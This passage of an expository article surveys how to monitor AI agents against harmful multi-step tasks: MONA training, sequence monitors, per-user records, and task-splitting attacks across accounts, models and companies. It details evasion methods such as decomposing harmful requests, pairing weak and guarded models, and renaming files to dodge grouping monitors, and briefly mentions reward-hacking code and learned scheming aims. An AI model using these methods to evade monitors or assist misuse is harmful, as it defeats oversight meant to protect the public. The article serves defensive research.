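These replies work well for tasks that an overseer can follow, including most of what office agents do. They are less convincing for the aeroplane, where a debate between AI systems would have to convey months of context. The objection about information seems the hardest to answer, because it concerns what the AI knows, and reading its proposals more carefully won't reveal that. The two-step experiments can't settle either question.

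Byrnes also objects that the AI may acquire long-term aims anyway. Predicting the future helps an AI predict what an auditor will approve, and an AI that comes to *want* the futures auditors like will do well in audits. Training would correct the AI if it gave up approval now for gains later. But as long as pursuing the long-term aim also wins approval, training reinforces that aim, which might then lead to harm in an unfamiliar situation. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from training that directly rewards unintended results.

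Byrnes expects advanced AI to learn in a way that resembles the human brain, and cautions that the criticisms may not apply to language models. In a 2025 essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes still rejects MONA, mainly because it would limit what an AI can do, but also argues that current methods for training language models resemble MONA in some ways, and that this has helped limit the damage from flawed rewards. Developers may give up that protection as they pursue more capable models. If so, MONA may be most useful for identifying which features of current training to keep.

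### Schemes that come from elsewhere

MONA removes a reason for the agent to learn a multi-step scheme, but it doesn't stop a person from using the agent to carry out their own. If a recruiter splits a request for the director's salary into several innocent-looking questions, a well-trained office agent will answer each one because each answer deserves approval. The agent isn't sacrificing anything now for a later reward, so there is no incentive for MONA to remove.

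An agent can also get its aims from sources other than reinforcement learning, such as imitating human text, a character its developers deliberately gave it, or hostile instructions in a file it reads while working. Such an agent might choose a step that commits its later steps to a plan, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no guarantee against it. Each step towards a serious multi-step hack might also happen to be the one that looks best to the overseer.

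Hacks that fit into a single step also remain possible. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a separate penalty for long code. They recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. A step must also be too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

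## Monitors that judge the whole sequence

A well-trained agent can still answer six innocent-looking questions from someone who is assembling the answers into something harmful. To prevent that, the operator needs a sequence monitor, which judges each step using the trace so far. In theory, this memory lets the monitor enforce rules that a memoryless check can't. But the monitor is usually a language model reading a long transcript, and it has to pick out a few harmful cases without flagging large numbers of honest users.

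### How a sequence monitor works

The monitor gives each step a suspicion score, often from 1 to 10, and raises a flag as soon as a score reaches the operator's threshold. If σ<sub>t</sub> is the score at step *t* and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which σ<sub>t</sub> ≥ θ.

A single high score raises an alarm, so false alarms become more likely as the task gets longer, as they do with a memoryless check.

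The monitor may score every message or only the agent's own messages and actions. If it also scores the user's messages, it can flag a request before the agent responds, but it must then judge the request without knowing what the agent will do.

The simplest way to give a monitor memory is to show it the whole transcript each time, which takes a lot of reading. For *N* messages of equal length, a memoryless check reads *N* messages in total, while a monitor that rereads everything at each message reads

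1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

That is about 15 times as much for a trace of 30 messages and 500 times for a trace of 1,000. Scoring less often reduces these multiples.

Another option is to keep less of the sequence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a compact running record of how far a conversation has drifted, what information has been disclosed and whether the model's refusals have softened. One of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested calls a language model twice. The first call picks out at least five quotations that bear on whether the agent is doing something suspicious. The second call scores those quotations, using only them and the user's first message.

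Some deployed systems already judge text in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an "exchange classifier" that reads each part of a chatbot's answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can catch text that would look harmless alone. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system, which judged inputs and outputs separately. That is about half the earlier rate, but the difference could be due to chance. At the earlier rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

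### What an attacker gains from a guarded model

A monitor for split tasks needs to be tested on attacks where splitting helps the attacker. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, where the attacker has two models. The weak model will attempt anything but lacks the knowledge to complete the task, while the strong model has the knowledge but refuses harmful requests. The attacker uses the weak model to divide the task into harmless-looking questions, puts those to the strong model, and uses the weak model to combine the answers.

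For a set of tasks *T*, Brown and colleagues define the uplift as

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share the weak model completes alone. If an attacker goes from 25% to 60%, the uplift is 35 percentage points. An attacker who reaches 60% on tasks that the weak model could already do 60% of the time has gained nothing, however many safeguards the method got past.

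Most existing test questions were no use for measuring this, because weak models could answer them or strong models didn't refuse them. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from a public collection on hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful, then applied three filters:

1. Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042 biology questions out of 4,800.
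2. A model with strong safety training, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
3. Two weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. This left 50.

A more detailed account in the same paper describes three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates, so roughly 1% survived. The 50 "right" answers are also only the ones that models agreed on, so some of them may be wrong.

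The table gives the share of these 50 questions that an attacker got right. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The last column uses an improved version of the splitting method.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
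| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, which almost never answered when asked directly. GPT-5 still refused about half of the smaller questions, but its answers to the other half raised the attacker's score to 50.6%. Splitting also beat the best jailbreak by 12 points against o3. Against the other five models, the best jailbreak did about as well as splitting or better.

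The uplift is smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6%, because guessing alone gets about 25% of four-option questions right. When the weak model answered the smaller questions itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 20 percentage points. With only 50 questions, a different selection could easily change that estimate by several points.

The result also depends on how capable the weak model is. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that anyone can download, scored 73% both by itself and with help from GPT-5, but 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. As free models improve, attackers have less reason to split questions of this kind, and monitoring the guarded model gives less protection. Brown and colleagues reply that a guarded service may still offer better tools or more speed. An attacker who can run a model at one token a second gets 100 times as much reasoning per hour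 from a service that runs the same model at 100 tokens a second.

### A record for each user

Brown and colleagues first tried to detect the split questions one at a time. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of these same attacks, its scores rose to 0.76 and 0.89.

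This test was hard because the harmless questions also came from the collection on hazardous knowledge, but it is fair for a company whose honest users include biologists.

The next step was to judge users instead of individual questions. The simplest version showed the monitor a user's most recent questions, as many as fit in its input. This worked when about half of those questions were harmful. It failed when the user asked many ordinary questions between harmful ones, because these pushed the earlier harmful questions out of the input.

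Brown and colleagues therefore keep the most suspicious questions instead of the most recent. The trained guard scores each question by itself, and the system stores each user's 30 highest-scoring questions across all sessions. Whenever the user asks something new, a language model reads the stored questions together and decides whether they form a harmful pattern. If it finds one, the system refuses that user's further requests.

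In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier questions, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge. With the smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was worse at judging single questions but better at combining them, so a company that picks its monitor by how well it classifies single messages may pick the wrong one.

The record also held up when harmful questions were rare. Suppose the operator wants to catch 90% of harmful cases. When one question in 100 was harmful, only 1.5% of the flags on single questions were correct, compared with 13% of the flags on users. At one in 4,000, the figures were close to zero and 17%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, since it sets flagged questions against flagged users. And even the better monitor wrongly accused between four and seven users for each one it caught. (The paper labels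 these error shares as false-positive rates, but each equals one minus the share of correct flags.)

The method's weak point is that a memoryless guard decides which questions to keep in the record. This works only if harmful questions look at least slightly worse than ordinary ones. If the office agent's user asks for two pay totals that differ by one person, neither request looks suspicious, and both may drop out of the record before any model compares them.

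The method also assumes the company can connect all of a person's requests. Someone who moves between accounts starts with an empty record each time. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes effort and money, that companies could verify identities as banks do, and that the switching may form a visible pattern. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiments didn't test any of them, and tasks split across accounts need different methods.

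### When a flag counts as timely

Brown and colleagues studied questions and answers. For agents, the most detailed test of sequence monitors is a benchmark by Pramod and colleagues at Oxford. It contains about 6,200 traces, and the team ran 17 monitor configurations on it.

The harmful split tasks came from an existing dataset that divides each task into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, acted as the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls, so nothing ran on a real system. The benchmark has 582 harmful traces of this kind, 583 harmless ones, and another 582 in which harmless requests are placed between the harmful ones. The remaining traces either end in a refusal or contain hidden instructions from an outsider.

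Earlier tests mostly asked whether a monitor flagged a trace at all. Pramod and colleagues also ask when, using three points in each harmful trace:

- *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself.
- *O* is the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal.
- *O*<sub>exec</sub> is the tool call that carries out the goal.

The harm window runs from *E* to *O*<sub>exec</sub>, and a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside that window. In one trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends out stolen data at message 68. A first flag at message 25 or 67 counts, but one at 14 is too early and one at 71 is too late. The typical window for a split task is 10 messages long.

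The table shows the main results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Each column uses the threshold that scores best on that measure while flagging at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall on split tasks | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | The agent's action | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| Everything so far | The overall intent | 0.956 | 0.166 |
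| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Selected quotations | How suspicious the agent is | 0.932 | 0.495 |

Giving the monitor the full history cut the share of harmful traces it missed from 22% to about 4%. Full-history monitors also had a higher AUC on split tasks with all nine models that ran both versions, so the advantage isn't specific to Gemma.

The memoryless check's score of 0.784 is surprisingly high. If every step of these tasks looked harmless alone, the check could hardly have told them apart from honest traces. It seems to have done so because many of the traces contain a step that looks bad by itself, such as using someone else's password. DecompBench is closer to the case that worries critics of per-step checks, since its subtasks passed guard models about 97% of the time. Sequence monitors may score below 0.956 on tasks like those, but their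 advantage over memoryless monitors could be larger.

The timing results look much worse than the recall. The best monitor put its first flag inside the window in only 49.5% of harmful traces. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the threshold using the same harmless traces on which they measured it. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the monitor that reads quotations scored 37.8%. It flagged 52% of the traces too early and 2% too late, and missed 8% entirely.

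An early flag is a mild kind of failure, since it still stops the harm. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message. Two were on steps that were arguably already harmful, and only one had no good reason behind it. The monitor that judges overall intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which counts as early under the scoring. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its result rose from 0.166 to 0.410.

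Other researchers would count many of these flags as successes. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) rates a detector higher the sooner it flags a harmful conversation, provided it stays accurate. That rule seems better for a theft that nobody can undo. The argument for a window is that a monitor could otherwise get a perfect score for speed by flagging the first message on any sensitive subject. A company needs both numbers, and probably shouldn't treat a flag on a draft email as an error.

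The benchmark has other limits. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results while knowing the harmful goal, which could have left clues that a real agent wouldn't. When the researchers regenerated 50 traces without telling the model the goal, the monitor flagged 40 instead of 42, so the model's knowledge of the goal doesn't seem to matter much. Language models also placed the start of each harm window. A model from another company repeated this work on 40 traces and chose the same message in 27. Pramod and colleagues add that good results here are little evidence of how the monitor would perform against an attacker deliberately trying to evade it.

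### Flags on an agent that refuses

A good monitor should tell an agent that does something harmful from one that declines to. To test this, Pramod and colleagues made "refusal twins". Each twin copies a harmful trace up to some point, and then the agent refuses to go on. They made three twins from each of 548 traces, with the refusal at *E*, at *O* or somewhere between.

The agent had done nothing harmful by the time it refused at *E*. With most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these traces, even though the operator had set them to flag at most 10% of harmless ones. They flagged the preparation before the refusal and almost never the refusal itself.

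The monitor that judges overall intent did much worse. With most models, it flagged more than 80% of the twins and gave the refusal message a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. In the refusals, the agent explains that the requests look like fraud or unauthorised access. The monitor has to rate the intent behind the requests, so it treats this explanation as confirmation and flags the agent when it has just prevented the harm.

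Whether that is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. A company that wants to find dangerous *users* may find the flag useful, because somebody did ask for a harmful task in pieces. If the company wants to stop dangerous *actions*, the flag takes a reviewer's time for an event that is already over.

### The question matters as much as the history

The same monitor failed almost completely on prompt injection, where the hostile instruction comes from a file or web page the agent reads. Its AUC was 0.521, compared with 0.960 on split tasks, and its false-positive rate was at least 63% at every threshold.

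The reason is that every trace in this part of the benchmark contains a hostile instruction, even the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the content of the conversation therefore finds the same alarming text in harmful and harmless traces. When Pramod and colleagues gave the monitor the same history but asked it to rate the agent's current action, the AUC rose to 0.985. On split tasks, the new question lowered the AUC by only 0.008.

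*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simpler setting, where an assistant serving several customers answers one of them with another's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value is plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, and a 20-line program catches every case. Nine language models averaged only 60.9% on this version, where guessing would give 50%. In a direct comparison, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models tested went up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may need less help, although the errors didn't track the models' general ability.

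The monitors in both studies were given the evidence but did badly until someone told them what to look for. This weakens the hope that a capable enough model will notice whatever is wrong if it can read the whole trace. An operator can tell a monitor to look for known dangers, but a split task may have a purpose that nobody thought to put in the instructions.

### One hundred harmful conversations in a million

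About half of the main split-task traces in the Oxford benchmark are harmful. In ordinary use the share, known as the base rate, is presumably tiny. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that the full-history monitor performs as it did in the benchmark, with a recall of 0.956 and a false-positive rate of 10%:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 99,990 |
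| Not flagged | 4 | 899,910 |

The monitor finds 96 of the 100 harmful conversations but raises about 100,000 flags, so only about one flag in 1,040 is correct. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 8,300 hours to review them all, or 87 hours for each harmful conversation found. The memoryless monitor would find 78 harmful conversations for the same amount of reviewing, so in this example memory helps the monitor find more of them but doesn't reduce the review time.

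In general, if π is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Because π is so small, *f* matters far more than *r*. A lower threshold could catch at most four more harmful conversations, while each percentage point added to *f* would produce 10,000 more flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets its classifiers to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. Lowering *f* to that rate would leave about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, *f* would have to be about 0.01%.

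A team that can review only 1,000 of the 100,000 flags will find one harmful conversation on average if it picks them at random. It does better to raise the threshold until about 1,000 flags remain, though some harmful conversations will then no longer be flagged.

Raising the threshold may not be possible, though. Many monitors give the top score to a fair number of harmless traces, and no threshold can separate those from harmful traces with the same score. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had a usable threshold at a false-alarm limit of 10%, but stricter limits were harder to meet. A limit of 2% would still mean 20,000 false alarms in this example, yet five of the six combinations of three main monitors and two kinds of attack tested with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold at that limit.

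Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only whole-number scores. A threshold of 9 flagged too many harmless traces, but a threshold of 10 caught 55% of the harmful split tasks with no false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, 55 correct flags with no false alarms would be far more useful than 96 correct flags mixed in with 100,000 false ones. But the test included only about 130 harmless traces, so the true false-positive rate could still be above 2%.

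A larger share of flags is correct where harm is more common. If one conversation in 100 is harmful, perhaps because the monitor is used only on accounts already under suspicion, about 9% of the flags are correct. In the calculation, a person reads every flag, but a second, more careful model could read them first, although two models that read the same trace will probably make some of the same mistakes. The agent could also ask the user to confirm what the task is for, which would take an honest user a few seconds. But interrupting one conversation in ten would still be a nuisance, and someone who has split a harmful task on purpose can lie.

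### When more history makes a monitor worse

A longer history contains more evidence of harm, but most of its text is irrelevant. The effect of this irrelevant text on the monitor depends on how much of it there is.

In the Oxford benchmark, adding a moderate number of harmless requests did little to hurt detection. The researchers inserted one into about half of the gaps between harmful requests, which lengthened the average trace from 30 messages to 42. A model can easily read that many messages and ignore the irrelevant ones. With Gemma 4, recall fell by one to five percentage points, depending on the monitor, and AUC barely changed.

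*Classifier Context Rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while tests of monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. The researchers took transcripts in which an agent does something dangerous and put 800,000 tokens of ordinary work in front of them. Three leading models of early 2026, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

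Actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to catch. With 500,000 tokens of ordinary work before the action and 100,000 after it, one monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of these actions. A version of Opus 4.6 that reasoned first did much better.

In this study, each dangerous action took up only a short stretch of the transcript, so the monitor only had to notice it. When a task is split, the monitor must also connect several stretches, none of which stands out. The researchers expect this to be even harder but didn't test it.

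The researchers found two partial remedies. Running the monitor more often lets it check an action while it is still recent. Reminding the monitor what to look for after every tool call helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Both remedies suit harmful actions that are visible at a single point. If the harm lies in the relation between step 40 and step 4,000, a monitor that runs at step 4,000 still has to recall step 40.

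More reasoning by the monitor doesn't always help either. Pramod and colleagues compared short answers with written-out reasoning for four kinds of monitor on split tasks. With Gemma 4, written-out reasoning raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 and took at least 49 times as much text. With Qwen3.6, it lowered the AUC slightly for all four kinds and took at least 38 times as much text.

Xu gives a mathematical reason why extra evidence can hurt. The proof concerns a monitor that runs the same request twice with different private data in the background, and raises a flag if any of the features it watches differ between the two answers. Let *P* be the share of leaks that show up in the features it already watches. A new feature carries a share *p* of the leaks and also varies harmlessly with probability *q*. Adding it improves the monitor only if

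*p*(1 − *q*)/*q* > *P*.

Suppose the monitor watches one feature that carries 60% of leaks and never varies harmlessly. Its accuracy, averaged over leaks and harmless cases, is 80%. A second feature carries another 10% of leaks but varies harmlessly 20% of the time. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.4, which is less than 0.6. Adding the feature therefore lowers the accuracy, from 80% to 78%. Although the new feature contains information about leaks, the added false alarms outweigh the added catches because the monitor treats every difference alike.

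A sequence monitor that reads a whole transcript doesn't need such a crude rule and could in principle give each message its proper weight. The experiments suggest that language models do this imperfectly, which would explain why some monitors do well when they read less. The monitor that reads only selected quotations had the best timing on split tasks, and the 30 most suspicious questions were more informative about a user than the most recent ones. Xu also cites a test on coding agents in which a monitor that tracked suspicious links between successive code changes did substantially better than monitors that saw more of the history. But someone has to decide in advance which links to record, so such a monitor may record nothing about a kind of harmful task that nobody foresaw.

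## Tasks split across accounts, models and companies

A sequence monitor can connect only the steps it receives. If someone splits a task between two conversations, a monitor that checks each conversation separately has two harmless traces, even if it remembers every step. Keeping a record for each user lets the monitor connect the halves, but only if both come from the same account at the same company.

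### One user, many conversations

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised weapon. A run succeeded if the attacker got at least half of what the project needed. That happened in 18.7% of runs when all the subtasks arrived in one message, 26% when they arrived one at a time in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh agent. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the subtasks were separated further. Separating the subtasks didn't make two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, noticeably easier to misuse.

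Isak and Dressman propose keeping a set of checklists for each user. Experts list the components of each kind of attack in advance, and the system ticks off a component whenever one of the user's conversations produces it. Ticks are permanent, so months of ordinary requests can't dilute the record, as they can when a monitor keeps only a summary. The system flags any user whose ticks cover a chosen share of a list. It can't recognise an attack that nobody has listed, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker stays on one account.

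### A strong model and a weak one

A person can also split a task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first full account of this. In many harmful tasks, the hard parts are harmless and only the easy parts are harmful. A capable model with safety training will do the hard parts, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest. The capable model never produces anything harmful, so even a flawless check on its output would find nothing to block.

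| Task | Weak model alone | Guarded model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Scripts for hacking | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2% | 0% | 30% |

The guarded model was Claude 3 Opus for the code and scripts, and DALL-E 3 for the images. On their own, Claude failed because it refused, and the weak models failed mostly because they lacked the skill. Splitting the coding task but giving every part to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining two models. The combination also did better in a fourth test, in which the models wrote tweets meant to turn simulated users against a politician. Its advantage grew from 5% to 33% when the same tweets had to work on two users at once.

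GPT-4 judged the code and scripts and also simulated the Twitter users, so the exact rates are uncertain. The jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain, but the tweet result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

Success rose with the quality of both models. When Claude 3 Opus did the hard part of the coding task, the success rate went from 4% with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 43% with the 70-billion-parameter version. Jones and colleagues therefore expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improved.

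Since then, the models that people can run without safeguards have improved enough to take over more of the work. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to plan hacking exercises and supervise agents that ran GPT-5.2 and never received the full objective. On a set of difficult exercises, the open model solved none alone and 36.7% to 40% with the stronger agents' help. In Brown's earlier test on hazardous biology, by contrast, the open model Qwen3-235B did as well alone as with GPT-5's help. The gap between open models and stronger ones seems to have closed for some kinds of knowledge and to remain wide for long technical work, though these tests used different models and tasks.

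Training on another model's answers narrows the gap further. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Alibaba had trained recent Qwen models partly on reasoning extracted from Claude. Such training can pass on Claude's abilities, but it doesn't pass on Claude's safeguards.

### Who combines the answers

Suppose three accounts each ask a company's model for one harmless piece of a harmful task. The accounts may belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking, or to one person who will combine the pieces. The company receives the same requests in the same order either way, so any monitor that relies only on those requests will treat the two cases alike.

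Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, even for monitors with unlimited memory and computing power that know exactly what each request provides. Reading the model's answers or internal activity doesn't help, because these depend on the requests and contain no information about what happens to the answers afterward. The rule is a hyperproperty, like the rule about numbers that open a safe, with the added difficulty that nobody knows which runs belong together.

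The monitor can still block pieces at random. If it can't distinguish the attacker's request from honest requests for the same piece, stopping half of the attacks means blocking half of those honest requests. It does best by choosing whichever necessary piece the fewest honest people want. Let *B* be the number of honest requests it blocks on average, and *D* the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The lowest success rate it can hold an attacker to, on the task it protects least, is then

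1 − *B*/*D*.

This assumes one attempt per piece. In the main test, *D* was 17.5% (1,998 of 11,393 honest requests), so halving the attacker's success would mean blocking almost 9% of honest requests.

The trade-off improves greatly if honest users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones. The monitor can then block newcomers, and in the same test it could stop every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of honest requests. But the monitor loses this advantage when attackers can retry. With a limit of 1% on blocked honest requests, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen. Attackers can also learn from each refusal. A simple learning program given only whether its requests passed reached 99.4% success, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

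Sun and colleagues tested practical monitors on 91 programming tasks that attackers split into pieces. The monitors were allowed to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Attackers completed 97.6% of the tasks against the best monitor that stayed within both limits. A monitor given perfect information about what each request provided stopped every attack, but it also blocked 22% of the honest requests for the same pieces. A monitor also given information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

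The 1% limit may be stricter than some companies would want, because it covers only people who ask for exactly the same things as an attacker. If these people sent one in 1,000 requests, blocking 22% of those requests would affect about 0.02% of all traffic. A company might accept that for the most dangerous subjects, although the people it turned away would often be the specialists who most need the answers. Real monitors would also block more, because their estimates of what a request provides are imperfect. When a language model had to catch every set of requests that completed a task, it wrongly flagged 48% of the sets that didn't.

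### Looking for related accounts

Requests that serve one goal often share a subject, file names or wording even when they come from different accounts. In 2026, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group has enough suspicious requests, or a new request looks suspicious enough, a language model checks whether the related requests together form an attack.

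The researchers hid split hacking tasks among ordinary conversations with agents and compared this monitor with one that read each conversation separately:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |

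Grouping caught more attacks, often earlier, and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But detection fell as harmless traffic grew, and a large company probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could spread one task's requests across several groups, so the researchers made the monitor compare each request with several related groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse a trick on one account after another.

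Sun and colleagues adapted the same design for their own test, and within their limits it blocked nothing. This is probably because their honest users wanted exactly the same pieces as the attacker, whereas the harmless traffic in the hacking test came from general coding and web tasks. Which test is closer to real use depends on how often honest users make the same requests as an attacker, and public collections of conversations don't show that.

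Companies also group conversations to find kinds of misuse that nobody has thought to look for. In Anthropic's system, described in *Clio* (2024), a language model extracts what each user wanted, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations and describes each group. Anthropic analysed millions of conversations this way and found spam campaigns that used several accounts. It has also used hierarchical summaries, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can notice a pattern that no single interaction shows.

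*CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that Clio protects privacy partly by discarding small groups of conversations, for instance those with fewer than 50. Clio can still detect a spam campaign with thousands of messages, but a theft split into six requests would either be discarded with the small groups or be spread across large, ordinary ones.

### Making new accounts expensive

Linking accounts is hard partly because attackers can get so many. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba's copying campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. An Anthropic study of cyber misuse drew on only 832 banned accounts from a full year. Copying a model isn't the same as splitting a harmful task, but the same resellers could supply accounts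 for either.

Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of its accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity if their accounts show signs of reselling or of access from unsupported countries. This makes each new account harder to obtain, which is the kind of limit on retries that Sun and colleagues recommend. These measures don't stop everyone. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

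Tiered access goes further by reserving some abilities for people the company has vetted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability. The standard version refuses advanced security work, such as writing code that demonstrates an attack. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, only a group of testers could use the full abilities at first, and defenders would get wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepts that the restrictions will also block some legitimate defensive work.

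Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology after its classifiers let through projects on venoms and toxins. The same work could lead to painkillers or weapons, and no classifier could reliably infer which the researcher wanted. Anthropic now considers trusted-access programmes the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities.

These programmes check who wants an answer as well as what it contains, so an attacker can't get restricted abilities by using many anonymous accounts. They do less against the method that Jones and colleagues described, because anyone can still use the standard version for hard, harmless work. The people doing the vetting also have to decide which institutions to trust. One grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked appeared to come from civilian scientists, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

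### When the pieces are at different companies

Even if a company could link all of a person's accounts perfectly, it would miss what that person does elsewhere. The covert research platform used a competitor's more permissive model for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Another operation in the September report, a network of more than 20 dating apps, split its work among different companies' models. Claude played over 4,700 invented people, a small model from another provider suggested replies for paid workers, and an image model made the pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud, which reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

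Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies in both cases. Since March 2025, some developers have also had a formal agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, under rules that protect confidentiality and comply with competition law. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

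This kind of exchange helps one company recognise an attack that another has already discovered. It is less suited to finding a task whose pieces look harmless at every company, because no company has a reason to report its piece. To find such a task, companies would have to compare ordinary customers' requests, which would be far more intrusive than sharing a list of jailbreaks. The Forum also has only six member firms, which Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed for Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If someone takes the harmful part of a task to any other provider, the exchange does not cover it.

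### Networks of agents with different owners

Agents may also divide work among themselves without anyone planning it. Suppose the office agent gives an accountant's agent the pay total for all ten employees and an insurer's agent the total for everyone except the director. If a recruiter's agent buys both figures, it can work out the director's salary, even though each firm's monitor examined only one permissible total.

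Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a much larger version of this problem. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that buy services from one another. Testing each agent separately could miss it, because the ability would belong to the network. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes that such agents trade in a controlled market with its own rules:

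- Each agent has a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, as does any agent it creates.
- A tamper-proof log records transactions and decisions, so investigators can trace harm back through a chain of agents.
- Circuit breakers slow or stop trading if activity rises suspiciously fast.
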